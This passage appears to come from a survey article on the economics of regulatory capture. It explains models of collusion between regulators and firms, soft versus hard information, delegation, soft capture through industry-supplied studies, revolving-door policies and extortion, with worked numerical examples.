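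The result about environmentalists and the firm's rent can reverse if the legislature can close an inefficient firm. Better organised environmentalists make it more expensive to keep an inefficient firm open, so the legislature may close it. The efficient firm then loses its whole rent.

### Uniform prices and useful bribes

Laffont and Tirole also use collusion to explain why a firm might charge everyone the same price when some customers cost more to serve. They take two groups of consumers with identical demands. Group 1 is cheaper to serve, and total cost is

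C = (β − e)(q₁ + q₂) + d(q₂ − q₁)

Supplying a unit to group 2 therefore costs 2d more than supplying one to group 1. The legislature knows β and d but not which group is cheaper to serve. The firm and the consumers know, but none of them can prove it, so the information is soft. This version has no regulator, and the group that is more expensive to serve bribes the firm directly.

An informed legislature would give group 1 the lower price. If the firm names the wrong group, the prices switch and it sells more to the expensive customers. Its managers then have to work harder to meet the cost target, so the firm will not lie unless someone pays it. Group 2 would pay for the lie, because it wants the lower price. Let Sⁿ(q) be the value that a group gets from q units after paying for them, and let λ_c be the consumers' transfer cost. The firm tells the truth if

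(1 + λ_c)[ψ(e + 2d(q₁ − q₂)/(q₁ + q₂)) − ψ(e)] ≥ Sⁿ(q₁) − Sⁿ(q₂)

The left side is what group 2 would have to spend to compensate the managers, and the right side is what it would gain. Both sides shrink as the two quantities get closer, but the left side also contains d. When d is small, compensating the managers costs almost nothing, and group 2 will pay for the lie unless the two quantities are equal. The legislature therefore sets a single price, and group 1 subsidises group 2.

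According to Proposition 4, this happens whenever d is below some threshold. Above it, prices differ, but the threat of collusion still lowers welfare. If d is very large, lying may cost the firm so much that the threat makes no difference. Laffont and Tirole suggest, as a possible example, the American coal shippers who had no alternative to the railways and successfully fought unrestricted price discrimination.

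Suppose that group 1 can organise too. It can then pay the firm to tell the truth, and Proposition 5 shows that the legislature may do best to allow this. The legislature cannot make this payment itself because the information is soft. But it can reduce its own payment to the firm by the amount of the bribe, so society loses only λ_c − λ on each unit of the bribe. If that difference is small, the legislature should allow bribes and let prices differ, whereas if d is small, it should set a single price and prevent bribes. If consumers did not know which group was cheaper to serve, the legislature could copy any payment they made, and bribes would serve no purpose.

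Bribes can also be useful when the evidence is hard, if an outside group can raise money more cheaply than the tax system. The environmentalists' payments would then replace part of the regulator's official pay. Laffont and Tirole rule this out by assuming that λ_e exceeds λ, which they consider reasonable for developed economies, where taxes are less distorting.

### How this differs from Stigler and Becker

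In Stigler's account, an industry obtains regulation from a political party in exchange for votes and money, and an organised opponent makes this harder. Of the occupations whose licensing he studied, only veterinarians had a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, which fits the idea that one group's pressure offsets another's. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm and environmentalists oppose each other over output but both want the same evidence hidden.

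Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argued that groups have less influence when the policies they want are wasteful. If more value is lost in transferring a subsidy from taxpayers to recipients, the recipients press less hard for it and the taxpayers resist more. In Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model, a group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because Becker considers the losses caused by taxes and subsidies, while Laffont and Tirole measure inefficiency by how much less the legislature knows than the firm.

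Stigler's theory predicts that a rich, well-organised group that wants the truth revealed will have influence over the agency because of its resources. Laffont and Tirole's theory predicts that those resources will not give it such influence, though the group might still influence the legislature directly.

### A legislature with interests of its own

The 1988 model assumes that the legislature serves only the public interest. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) described the theory that Stigler began as presuming that politicians are self-interested and that interest groups can win them over with financial or other support. Stigler called the political party "the appropriate seller" of regulation. If he is right, a bonus that makes the regulator report honestly to the legislature may only deliver the evidence to politicians who favor another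 interest group.

Laffont and Tirole admit that their assumption is an oversimplification and defend it in three ways:

- Studying a corruptible agency under an honest legislature is a first step towards a more general theory, and it already produces many results.
- The "regulator" in the model can stand for the agency together with the members of the congressional committee that oversees it. The "legislature" is then everyone else in Congress.
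- The method also works for a legislature that wants something other than social welfare, provided that it is trying to control what the agency does.

Treating the committee as part of the regulator is the most useful of these replies, because an industry often concentrates its efforts on the few politicians who supervise its agency. This reply does not help if the industry has won over a majority of the legislature. The method would still apply, but the results could change. A legislature that valued a dollar of the firm's profit as highly as a dollar of the taxes that fund it would have no reason to pay for evidence that reduces the firm's rent.

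Laffont and Tirole also concede that their model cannot explain why laws limit what regulators may do, because taking options away from a benevolent legislature can only reduce welfare.

### Why deny a regulator the power to pay?

In *Regulatory Institutions*, their companion paper of 1990, Laffont and Tirole assume benevolent founders instead of a benevolent legislature. The founders write a constitution, or a statute, for officials who may collude with industry. Because they cannot foresee every technology, they tell the regulator to maximise welfare with whatever powers they allow it. If they could describe every situation in advance, they would need only courts to enforce the text.

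American regulators could not give electricity and telephone companies public money, so the companies had to cover all their costs from what customers paid. French regulators could. An honest regulator does better with this power, because it can keep the price near marginal cost and cover fixed costs from taxes. The paper therefore starts from the puzzle of why American regulators lacked it.

A dishonest regulator changes the comparison between regulation with and without public payments. Laffont and Tirole assume that only the firm's fixed cost is uncertain, and that the regulator knows it but cannot prove it. If the regulator reports a high cost when the cost is low, the firm's managers can exert less effort, and the firm gains the same amount, Φ(e), with or without public payments.

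The difference is who pays for the regulator's lie. If the regulator can use public money, taxpayers pay and the price does not change. Taxpayers are too dispersed to act and consumers have no reason to investigate, so the regulator lies whenever the firm is efficient. If public payments are banned, the lie raises the price. The regulator must announce its proposed price at a hearing, and consumers can then act as watchdogs (outside groups that check on an official). They can spend E to find hard evidence of the true cost and take it to court. The court corrects the price, and the regulator loses its income s.

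Consumers would not investigate a regulator that was always honest, and a regulator that nobody investigated would always lie. In equilibrium, the regulator lies just often enough to make an investigation break even. When it reports a high cost, consumers investigate with probability

y = Φ(e)/[Φ(e) + (1 + λ_f)s]

For example, if the firm's bribe is worth 1 to the regulator and the regulator's salary is 1, consumers investigate half the time. If the salary is 3, they investigate a quarter of the time. A flat salary did nothing to prevent collusion in the 1988 model, but it helps here because a regulator caught lying forfeits it.

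The ban can therefore raise welfare when investigation is cheap, bribery is wasteful, and a price that covers all costs is close to the ideal one. If there is little uncertainty about the firm's cost, the regulator should keep the power to pay. In this version, a lower E always favours the ban, and so does a higher λ_f. The effect of λ_f is odd because one might expect restrictions to matter most where bribery is easy. Laffont and Tirole doubt that this last result is general, because a public auditor could also check the regulator where payments are legal. In their simulations with uncertain marginal cost instead of uncertain fixed cost, changes in E or λ_f could favour either rule. They also give an example in which leaving a monopoly unregulated is better than both.

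Public auditors could in principle replace consumers as watchdogs, but their rewards are hard to set in advance. A reward large enough for exposing an inflated price would be far too large for finding that an agency had bought the wrong pencils. Consumers' reward adjusts by itself, because they gain more from correcting a more expensive mistake. Laffont and Tirole compare this with a patent, which pays an inventor roughly in line with the value of the invention.

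The state can also pay part of the consumers' costs, as some American programmes do for groups that take part in hearings. In the model, the subsidy makes the regulator lie less often, although it does not directly make consumers investigate more. The best subsidy is the largest possible if taxes distort the economy little, and zero if they distort it a lot.

Watchdogs can take bribes too, either to stop looking or to keep quiet about what they find. Laffont and Tirole assume that consumers do not take bribes, and leave open whether the people who represent consumer groups are any harder to bribe than auditors or congressional committees. They also assume that the founders are benevolent. They suggest replacing this assumption with a model in which consumers, taxpayers, the industry and the agency all lobby over the rules, but do not build one.

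## When the regulator's information cannot be proved or comes from the firm

Laffont and Tirole's bonus depends on hard information, but much of what a regulator knows is soft. Even written records can mislead: Baliga cites Dalton's 1959 book *Men Who Manage*, which describes managers who adjusted their records towards ideal cost figures and others who invented employees to make costs look higher.

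A regulator with soft information, which cannot be proved, could claim the bonus regardless of what it had found. Tirole conjectured in 1986 that such information is useless once the supervisor (here, the regulator) and the agent (the firm) collude. Later economists showed that it can still have value, either because bribery may waste money or because the regulator may know too little about the firm to strike an efficient deal with it.

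### Comparing two reports

The firm usually knows what the regulator has found, so the legislature can ask both of them. In Baliga's scheme, the regulator and the firm each announce either "low cost" or "nothing found". In the earlier example, the cost is 8 or 10 and half of every bribe is lost (λ_f = 1). The scheme then works as follows:

- If both announce "nothing found", the firm receives 10 for the service and the regulator receives no bonus.
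- If both announce "low cost", the firm receives 8 and the regulator receives a bonus of 1.
- If they disagree, neither receives anything.

Neither party gains by lying alone, because the two reports would then differ. If the regulator has learned that the cost is 8, they could agree to announce "nothing found". The firm would gain 2, but a bribe of 2 is worth only 1 to the regulator, the same as the bonus it would give up. If the regulator has found nothing, they could agree to announce "low cost" and share the bonus. But a firm with a cost of 8 would lose its rent of 2, a firm with a cost of 10 would produce at a loss of 2, and a bonus of 1 cannot cover either loss.

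Supervision therefore saves the legislature 0.25 on average, the same as with hard information. The legislature pays nothing when the reports differ, so it might bribe one party to contradict the other. Baliga prevents this by making the legislature forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ.

The scheme is harsh in practice, because an honest misunderstanding between the regulator and the firm would leave the public without the service. It also depends on the regulator never making mistakes, since in Baliga's model the regulator finds either the truth or nothing.

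In *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, Cont examined what happens when the regulator can be wrong and the firm can vary its effort. He also added a kind of information between hard and soft, which the regulator can forge with the firm's help, such as an audit based on documents the manager selected. He found that forgeable evidence is worth no more to the legislature than an unsupported claim.

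If the regulator can make errors, it can tell a new lie. When it reports that a firm is probably inefficient, the legislature asks an inefficient firm for nearly full effort, which raises an efficient firm's rent. An efficient firm therefore does best when the regulator mistakes it for an inefficient one, and it will pay the regulator to report that finding falsely. A regulator that never errs cannot tell this lie, because an efficient firm could not have produced the finding. In Cont's model, soft information is as good as hard information only when the regulator never errs.

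With an error-prone regulator, Cont found a minimum standard of accuracy. In the notation used here, soft information has value only if the share of the regulator's findings that are correct exceeds

(1 + λ_f)/(1 + 2λ_f)

If half of every bribe is lost (λ_f = 1), the regulator is worth having only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. If λ_f is 0.25, the threshold rises to 83%. If bribery wastes nothing, no regulator is accurate enough. By contrast, when the regulator's evidence is hard and nobody can forge it, a regulator that costs nothing to employ is always worth having.

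A regulator's hopes for its next job also affect the comparison. Chiou tested how far Baliga's result extends and found that such career concerns can make collusion worse. When they do, the principal does better to withhold part of the regulator's record from future employers.

### A regulator that does not know the firm's cost

Baliga and Cont assume that some fixed share of every bribe is lost. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) instead assume that money passes between the regulator and the firm without loss and that the two can enforce any side contract. The only obstacle to collusion in their model is that the regulator does not know the firm's cost when it proposes the deal.

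The model runs in this order:

1. The firm learns its cost per unit, which is either θ₁ (low) or θ₂ (high). The gap between them is Δθ.
2. The regulator and the firm both see a signal. A low signal makes a low cost more likely and a high signal makes a high cost more likely, but either signal can occur with either cost.
3. The legislature offers contracts to both parties, and each accepts or refuses.
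4. The regulator proposes a side contract. It sets out what the two will tell the legislature for each cost the firm might admit to, and what the regulator will pay the firm in each case.
5. The firm accepts or refuses, the parties report, and production takes place.

A legislature that saw the signal itself would use it to decide how much a high-cost firm should produce. A low-cost firm that imitates a high-cost one earns Δθ on every unit. After a low signal, the firm probably has a low cost, so the legislature cares more about this rent and orders less from a high-cost firm. If R′(q) is the value of one more unit, the best output satisfies

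R′(q) = θ₂ + [Pr(low cost | signal)/Pr(high cost | signal)] × Δθ

In an invented example, a unit costs 8 or 10, so Δθ is 2. The legislature orders 4 units from a high-cost firm after a low signal and 6 units after a high signal. A low-cost firm earns a rent of 2 × 4 = 8 in the first case and 2 × 6 = 12 in the second. If the signal is low, the firm and the regulator can together gain 4 by reporting that it was high.

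Suppose also that, after a low signal, the firm has a low cost two times in three. The legislature can then prevent collusion by adding the following payments to the regulator's salary, where a negative number is a fine.

| Signal that the regulator reports | Firm turns out to have a low cost | Firm turns out to have a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +4 | −8 |
| High | 0 | 0 |

The bonus of 4 equals the most a low-cost firm would pay to have the low signal misreported. The fine of 8 recovers the cost of the bonus on average, because a regulator that reports a low signal receives 4 with probability 2/3 and pays 8 with probability 1/3.

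The regulator would gain nothing from another lie, reporting a low signal as high to avoid the fine of 8. If the signal is low and the firm's cost is high, this lie would make the regulator and the firm 8 better off together. But the regulator has to propose the deal before it knows the firm's cost. Under the deal, a high-cost firm would produce 6 units instead of 4, so a low-cost firm could earn 12 instead of 8 by pretending its cost is high. The regulator would have to pay the low-cost firm 4 more to keep it honest. It would make this extra payment two times in three and avoid the fine one time in three. Both amounts average 2.67, so they cancel out.

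Like the legislature, the regulator therefore has to leave the firm a rent to learn its cost, and this rent uses up what the two would jointly gain from a lie. If the regulator knew the cost, it could make the deal only when the cost was high and pay the firm nothing extra. The legislature would then have to order the same output after either signal, and the regulator would be useless.

A fine of 8 exposes an official to serious risk. A risk-neutral regulator, who cares only about average income, accepts it, and the legislature does as well as if it had seen the signal itself. A risk-averse regulator wants compensation for the risk. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues model this with the utility function (1 − e^(−rx))/r, where x is income and r measures the dislike of risk. If r is 0.1 and the outputs stay at 4 and 6, their formula gives a fine of about 4.3 instead of 8. The regulator then keeps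 about 1.2 on average after a low signal, which the legislature pays.

The legislature can reduce this expense by moving the two outputs closer together, which reduces the stake, the bonus and the fine. The more risk-averse the regulator is, the closer the legislature moves them. If the regulator is infinitely risk-averse, the legislature ignores the signal, but for any finite degree of risk aversion the regulator still has some value.

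### Why a perfect signal is worthless

Let ε be the probability that the signal matches the firm's cost. If ε is one half, the legislature learns nothing from the signal. If ε is 1, the regulator knows the firm's cost. It can pay the firm just that cost, keep the whole rent, and report whatever suits them both, so the legislature in effect faces a single merged firm. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that the legislature's expected welfare is the same at both extremes as it would be with no regulator. When the regulator is risk-averse, the legislature therefore does best with an accuracy somewhere in between.

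The size of the fine helps explain why the value disappears near the upper end. If the two costs are equally likely and ε is 0.99, a low signal is wrong only once in a hundred cases. To recover the cost of the bonus from a risk-neutral regulator, the legislature would have to set the fine at 99 times the stake. No risk-averse official would accept such a fine without a large premium, and few could pay it.

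This result appears to contradict Baliga and Cont, for whom a regulator who never errs is best, because the models treat the transfer cost differently. In Baliga's and Cont's models, the legislature can outbid the firm because part of every bribe is lost, however much the regulator knows. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues set λ_f to zero, so the legislature's only advantage is the regulator's ignorance. A real regulator probably faces both obstacles to collusion, the loss on bribes and its own ignorance, and greater accuracy would remove only the second.

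*A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998) finds that the best contract with a risk-averse regulator and soft information is the same as the one in a simple model with hard information and a fixed transfer cost. The equivalent transfer cost depends on the stake, the accuracy of the signal and the regulator's risk aversion. This gives λ_f a partial foundation, but a legislature cannot treat λ_f as constant when it gives a regulator better information.

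### Contracting with the regulator alone

A legislature could deal only with the regulator and let it hire and pay the firm. In the 2003 model, the legislature does exactly as well this way as by contracting with both the regulator and the firm, even though delegation looks risky when they are likely to collude. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call this result the Equivalence Principle.

By contracting with the firm directly, the legislature gains control only over how much the firm earns if it rejects the regulator's side contract. Raising that amount would make collusion more efficient, because the regulator would have to leave a low-cost firm a large rent in any case and so would have less reason to avoid lies that increase the rent. The legislature therefore wants the firm to earn as little as possible when it refuses. Delegation already ensures this, because a firm that refuses the regulator's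 offer has no contract.

Under direct contracting, a firm might reject a side contract to change the regulator's opinion of its cost, and the two could end up in a different arrangement that is worse for the legislature. Delegation also removes this ambiguity about the outcome, because the firm earns nothing by refusing, whatever the regulator concludes.

Celik's *Mechanism design with collusive supervision* (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, delegation leaves the principal worse off than having no supervisor, under a standard condition on how the agent's types are distributed. Contracting with both parties leaves the principal better off than having no supervisor.

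The disagreement comes from what the supervisor observes. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, there are two possible costs and two possible signals, and either signal can occur with either cost. In Celik's model, the agent has one of three types, and the supervisor learns which group that type belongs to. For example, a regulator might learn that the cost is either 8 or 9, which rules out 10. Celik also does not let the colluding parties randomise their reports. In 2003 Faure-Grimaud and colleagues considered it an open question whether their principle would hold with more than two costs under their other assumptions.

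In *Consulting collusive experts*, Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020) changed the timing instead. In the two earlier models, the supervisor agrees to take part before it negotiates with the agent. This timing suits an auditor who has never met the company. But a regulator and a utility, or a credit rating agency and a borrower, often know each other already and can decide together whether to accept the principal's terms. A regulator that learns the firm has a high cost can then refuse the contract and avoid the fine of 8, so the legislature can no longer recover the cost of its bonuses in advance.

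Under these conditions, delegation is always worse than having no expert. An expert who hires the firm has to leave it a rent to learn its cost, so the expert treats this rent as part of the cost of supply. If F is the probability that the cost is θ or less and f is its density, both given the expert's signal, the expert acts as though a unit cost

θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

Suppose that, given the signal, every cost between 8 and 10 is equally likely. A firm with a cost of 9 then counts as costing 9 + 1 = 10, and the principal must pay the expert a second rent on top of that. Mookherjee and colleagues call this the double marginalization of rents. The principal would do better to ignore the expert and deal with the firm at its true cost.

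Consulting the expert while also contracting with the firm is usually worthwhile. The contract gives the firm an alternative to the expert's side contract, which makes it harder for the expert to design a profitable one. The principal can also exploit the difference between its own beliefs and the expert's by ordering more over a range of costs where the expert expects the firm's rents to be lower than the principal does, and less where the expert expects them to be higher. This requires the principal to be able to adjust the quantity it orders. If the good is indivisible and the principal values it highly enough, consulting the expert may not benefit the principal.

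| | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues | Celik | Mookherjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor learns | One of two signals, each possible with either cost | Which group the agent's type belongs to | A partly informative signal of a general kind |
| Can the two collude over whether to take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Delegation compared with no supervisor | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Contracting with both compared with no supervisor | Better, and equal to delegation | Better | Usually better |

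The last column seems the most realistic for most regulated industries, because agencies and firms deal with each other for years. Direct contracting is also the safer choice, since it does at least as well as delegation in all three models, although it costs more to administer. Mookherjee and colleagues describe a compromise in which the expert normally handles everything but the firm can ask the principal to take over. The firm never needs to appeal, because the option alone limits what the expert can demand.

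They also considered an expert who cares about the firm's welfare, as an official might after years of friendly meetings. Such an expert demands less profit, which helps the principal, but also colludes more smoothly with the firm. When the principal contracts with both parties, the second effect is larger, so personal ties leave the principal worse off.

### Soft capture

The regulator in all these models obtains its own information for free. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, considered a regulator that has to pay for an investigation but can use the firm's figures instead. They use "soft capture" to mean the influence that the firm gains by producing the information that the regulator passes on. The *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2017.

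The legislature in this model can see whether the regulator has submitted a report but cannot judge its quality, so it can only pay for the existence of a report. Soft capture then develops in four steps:

1. The legislature offers the regulator a payment m, which just covers the cost of a proper investigation.
2. The firm supplies a study of its own, free of charge. The study is less accurate than an investigation would be.
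3. The regulator submits the firm's study, collects m, and saves the cost of investigating.
4. The legislature sets the firm's contract on weaker information, and an efficient firm keeps a larger rent.

Suppose an investigation would be right 90% of the time and cost 0.5, while the firm's study is right 70% of the time. With the outputs and costs of the earlier example, an efficient firm earns 8 after a correct signal and 12 after a wrong one. Its expected rent is 8.4 with the investigation and 9.2 with its own study. If the regulator uses the firm's study instead of investigating, the firm gains 0.8 and the regulator gains 0.5, as long as the legislature believes the regulator did the work.

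Neither side has to offer a bribe or promise anything, because the regulator is better off using the study whatever the firm does afterwards, and the firm is better off supplying it. Agrell and Gautier suggest that the regulator also gains some protection that their equations leave out. A firm is unlikely to appeal against a decision based on its own figures, and the regulator has a document to show if the legislature asks how it decided.

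The legislature has to keep paying for the investigation even though it does not happen. An efficient firm would rather supply no information about its cost, because any information reduces its rent. It supplies a study only because the regulator would otherwise produce a better one. If the legislature cut the payment below 0.5, the regulator would have no reason to investigate, and the firm would stop sending studies.

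A legislature that understands this has three options. It can do without the regulator and rely on what it already knows. It can tolerate soft capture and treat the report as 70% accurate rather than 90%. Or it can pay the regulator based on whether the report was right, which is possible because the firm's later choice of contract reveals whether its cost was high or low.

Payment by results is expensive. The investigation costs 0.5 and raises the chance of a correct report by only 0.2, so the reward for a correct report has to be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to cover that cost. An efficient firm would also pay the regulator up to 0.8 to stop the investigation. If half of every bribe is lost and half of all firms are efficient, the bribe is worth 0.2 to the regulator on average, and the reward has to rise to (0.5 + 0.2)/0.2 = 3.5. The regulator earns the reward nine times in ten, so the legislature pays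 3.15 on average instead of 0.5. The legislature would rather tolerate soft capture unless the more accurate information is worth at least 2.65 to it.

The remedies from the 1988 model therefore work differently here. Laws against bribery do not prevent soft capture, because the firm pays no bribe. They help only once the legislature pays the regulator by results, and in the example they could then lower the reward from 3.5 to no less than 2.5. A bonus for submitting a report does not help, because the regulator can earn it by submitting the firm's study.

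The regulator's expertise is useful even when the regulator does not use it. A firm that can choose the quality of its study makes it just good enough that the legislature does not switch to a stricter arrangement. If the regulator could investigate more accurately, the firm has to supply a more accurate study.

Agrell and Gautier illustrate the idea with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It relied heavily on standards that trade and professional associations had written. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, it used industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

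In 2001, Sweden's energy regulator endorsed a voluntary code on power cuts that the electricity industry had drafted. Parliament later asked for independent rules, but the regulator's 2005 proposal kept the structure and compensation amounts of the industry's code. Both cases are consistent with the model but do not test it. OSHA may have been unable to afford its own studies, and Agrell and Gautier themselves suggest that high cost estimates may have helped OSHA justify its rules politically.

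### Ignorance, dependence and collusion

A weak report can have three causes that look the same to the legislature. The regulator may have been unable to find out more (ignorance), may have passed on the firm's account because checking it took too much effort (dependence), or may have known better and kept quiet in return for a favour (collusion). Different measures work against each cause.

| Cause | What helps | What does not help |
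|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | More staff, better methods, rights to inspect the firm | A bonus for evidence the regulator has no means of finding |
| Dependence | Expertise that makes an independent check credible; pay tied to whether the report proves right | Laws against bribery; payment for submitting a report |
| Collusion | A reward that matches the largest bribe; a smaller stake; a higher transfer cost | A higher flat salary |

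A larger budget can reduce a regulator's ignorance if the agency spends it on finding things out. It does not by itself reduce dependence on the firm, because Agrell and Gautier's regulator already receives the full cost of an investigation and keeps the money. The budget has to make independent work more accurate or cheaper, or the legislature has to change what it pays for. If the regulator is colluding, better information may only give it more to sell. In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, a regulator that knows everything about the firm is worth no more than one that knows nothing.

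Preventing collusion can also leave the regulator less informed. *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, which draws its examples from financial regulation, models an interest group that supplies useful information partly to gain influence over the agency. If the agency were immune to influence, the group would supply less information. In that model, the legislature does best to choose an official whom the group can influence but who starts out more opposed to the group than the legislature is.

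## How the side deal is struck and enforced

No court will enforce a bribe, so the firm could refuse to pay after getting a lenient report, or the regulator could take the money in advance and still report the truth. Since each side should expect the other to cheat, it is not obvious why they would make a deal at all. Laffont and Tirole, like most economists who followed them, assume that the side contract binds both parties. Without that assumption, the legislature would have no reason to pay its regulator a bonus to resist bribes.

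De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that economists often defend the assumption by pointing to emotions, reciprocity or reputation, and cite Tirole's 1992 survey as an example. Later models focus on reputation, where each side keeps its promise today because breaking it would end a profitable relationship.

### Repeated dealing and the age of the agency

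*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the product of repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. The transfer cost, which is fixed in the 1988 model, depends here on the regulatory institutions, which constrain the group's influence.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model of how such an agency ages, the legislature can fix the firm's future output in advance but cannot commit to the regulator's future pay. The legislature's contract prevents collusion, but over time output moves further from the best level it could otherwise achieve. Capture therefore does increasing harm through distorted rules, not more frequent bribes, and an old agency may perform badly even if its officials have never taken a bribe. Agencies can also decline for other reasons, such as outdated methods, so poor performance in old agencies would not by itself confirm the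 model.

A long relationship might also help the regulator, who can build a reputation for being strict. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2020) models a patient regulator who can use this reputation to deter agents who care only about the present. Patient agents in a long relationship with the regulator still try bad behaviour now and then, so reputation alone never makes them behave well permanently.

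Replacing officials frequently to break up these relationships creates a different problem. In *Squawk and Capture*, Leaver (2001) argues that a regulator on a fixed-term contract wants to impress future employers. The firm can exploit this by publicising the quality of decisions that go against it and staying silent about those in its favour. If her term is short enough, the regulator favours the firm more often to protect her reputation, without the firm having to pay her.

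### Why a job can work better than a bribe

Replacing officials also fails if the firm outlasts them and each official can see how it treated the last one. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a firm seeks approval for a new product each period. If the product is unsafe, the official finds evidence of this and can sometimes hide it, at some cost to herself. The legislature approves the product unless she reports the evidence. Each official serves for one period and then looks for a job.

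The firm wants officials to expect a well-paid job if they report nothing. Once it has its approval, it could save money by offering only the market wage. But the next official can see whom the firm hired and roughly what it pays. If the firm pays only the market wage, later officials will report honestly, and it will lose the approvals it could have gained from their silence.

The firm's promise is credible if these future gains are worth more than the money it would save. Let g be the firm's average gain per period from hidden evidence, and h the probability that an official finds evidence she cannot hide. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The most the firm can credibly promise above the market wage is

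δg/(1 − δh)

In De Chiara and Schwarz's diagrams, an approval is worth 20 to the firm. Officials find damaging evidence that they can hide in one period out of ten, so g is 2, and evidence that they cannot hide in another four, so h is 0.4. If δ is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise up to 2.81. This is enough to capture an official, who needs only 0.5 to make up for the cost of hiding evidence. If δ is below about 0.23, the firm cannot credibly promise even 0.5, and capture does not occur. A low δ can represent a firm that rarely deals with the agency.

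When the bribe is secret, the firm has no similar reason to keep its word. The next official sees the lenient report but not whether the firm paid for it, so the firm can withhold the bribe without consequence. Paying in advance fails too, because the official can keep the money and report honestly. Officials could warn one another about firms that don't pay, but a warning might reach the press or the legislature. In the model, officials send no warnings if doing so carries even a small cost. De Chiara and Schwarz add that if the authorities ignored signs of corruption, such as an official's expensive car, firms would make their bribes as visible as possible.

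A job the firm gives a regulator is visible but easy to defend as an ordinary hire. The two sides never need to discuss a deal, so whistleblower protection does little to prevent this kind of capture.

The argument against secret bribes depends on officials serving for a limited time. A regulator who dealt with the same firm indefinitely would know whether it had paid her, and could stop cooperating if it had not.

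### When to close the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of officials into the industry they regulated. The legislature could ban such moves entirely, but the industry would then lose the officials' expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz instead propose a conditional ban. Only officials who report evidence against the firm may work in the industry afterwards, so the firm cannot use a job to reward silence.

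The legislature could also leave the revolving door open and pay the official a bonus for evidence. In the example, the firm can promise the official 2.81 and hiding evidence costs him 0.5, so the bonus has to be 2.31.

The table compares these policies with an ideal case in which officials report honestly without a bonus and the industry can still hire them. An unsafe product causes damage of 30, officials find evidence in half of all periods, and the shadow cost of public funds (λ) is 0.3. The industry gains v from each official it hires.

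| Policy | Average loss per period if v = 0.5 | Average loss per period if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate capture | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Pay a bonus for evidence | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Blanket ban | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Conditional ban | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The conditional ban beats the blanket ban because the industry can still hire half of the officials. With these numbers, it also beats the bonus as long as v is below about 0.69. If v is 2, a blanket ban does more damage than capture. When the firm and the agency deal with each other more often, the legislature has to pay a larger bonus, but the loss from a ban stays the same. The conditional ban is therefore most useful in industries where such dealings are common.

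American procurement rules already contain a temporary ban of this kind. An official who handled a contract above a certain value cannot accept pay from the contractor. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest similar rules for patent examiners and for the experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. The ban would have to cover the whole industry, including its law firms and consultants, because otherwise firms could take turns hiring one another's regulators.

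A conditional ban is not always practical:

- It requires a clear difference between favourable and unfavourable reports. It may be hard to tell whether a prosecutor obtained a harsh enough fine, for example, so a blanket ban may be the only option.
- A firm that can make its product safer may invest less in safety, because it can hire officials only after they find something wrong.
- An official who can fabricate evidence may do so to qualify for a job.

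Many countries instead make officials wait before they join the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that the length of this cooling-off period should also depend on the official's report, and that a single period for all agencies is unlikely to be best. If the period is too long, the firm, the officials and the public can all be worse off.

De Chiara and Schwarz also consider a firm that can enforce a secret bribe at a cost. The firm then uses either bribes or jobs, but not both. With the numbers above, it prefers bribes if it loses less than about 16% of each bribe, meaning a transfer cost (λ_f) below about 0.19. Cheap bribery makes the promise of a job less credible, because a firm that broke the promise could switch to bribes. Stricter laws against bribery may therefore push firms towards offering jobs, and closing the revolving door may push them towards bribes. They suggest that this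 may help explain why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door in rich ones.

### Rewards that encourage extortion

A bonus for damaging evidence can also let a regulator threaten an innocent firm. This is extortion rather than bribery, because the firm pays to avoid a report that is worse than it deserves, not to get one that is better.

Mishra and Mookherjee, in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, give the example of medieval tax farming, in which tax collectors threatened to overstate the incomes of people who didn't pay bribes. Letting inspectors keep every fine removes their reason to overlook offences but gives them a strong reason to invent them. People who expect false accusations also have less reason to obey the law.

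Mishra and Mookherjee's remedy is to lower the legal fine. Suppose the government wants a polluter to pay 10. The polluter can appeal against a false report at a cost of 1, which it recovers if it wins, and it wins half the time. An inspector can then extract up to 1 above the correct fine before the polluter prefers to appeal. In general, if an appeal costs L and succeeds with probability x, the inspector can extract

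L(1 − x)/x

The government can set the legal fine at 9, so that the polluter pays the intended penalty of 10 including the extorted payment, and recover the lost revenue by cutting the inspector's salary. This remedy costs more if inspectors have little wealth and the government cannot cut their salaries far enough.

In Tirole's model, a supervisor with hard evidence cannot credibly threaten to hide evidence that helps the agent, because she earns nothing for an empty report. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun changed one assumption in *Bribery vs. extortion* (2008; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2010). In their model, a supervisor can hide evidence on her own but needs the agent's cooperation to forge it. For example, a police officer and a drunk driver could together replace the driver's blood sample with a clean one.

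The agent in this model either works or shirks. High output proves that it worked, but low output may be bad luck, so the principal then sends the supervisor to investigate. She either learns the truth or finds nothing. An invented wage of 10 shows how attempts to prevent bribery lead to extortion:

1. The principal pays the agent 10 if the supervisor proves that it worked, and nothing otherwise.
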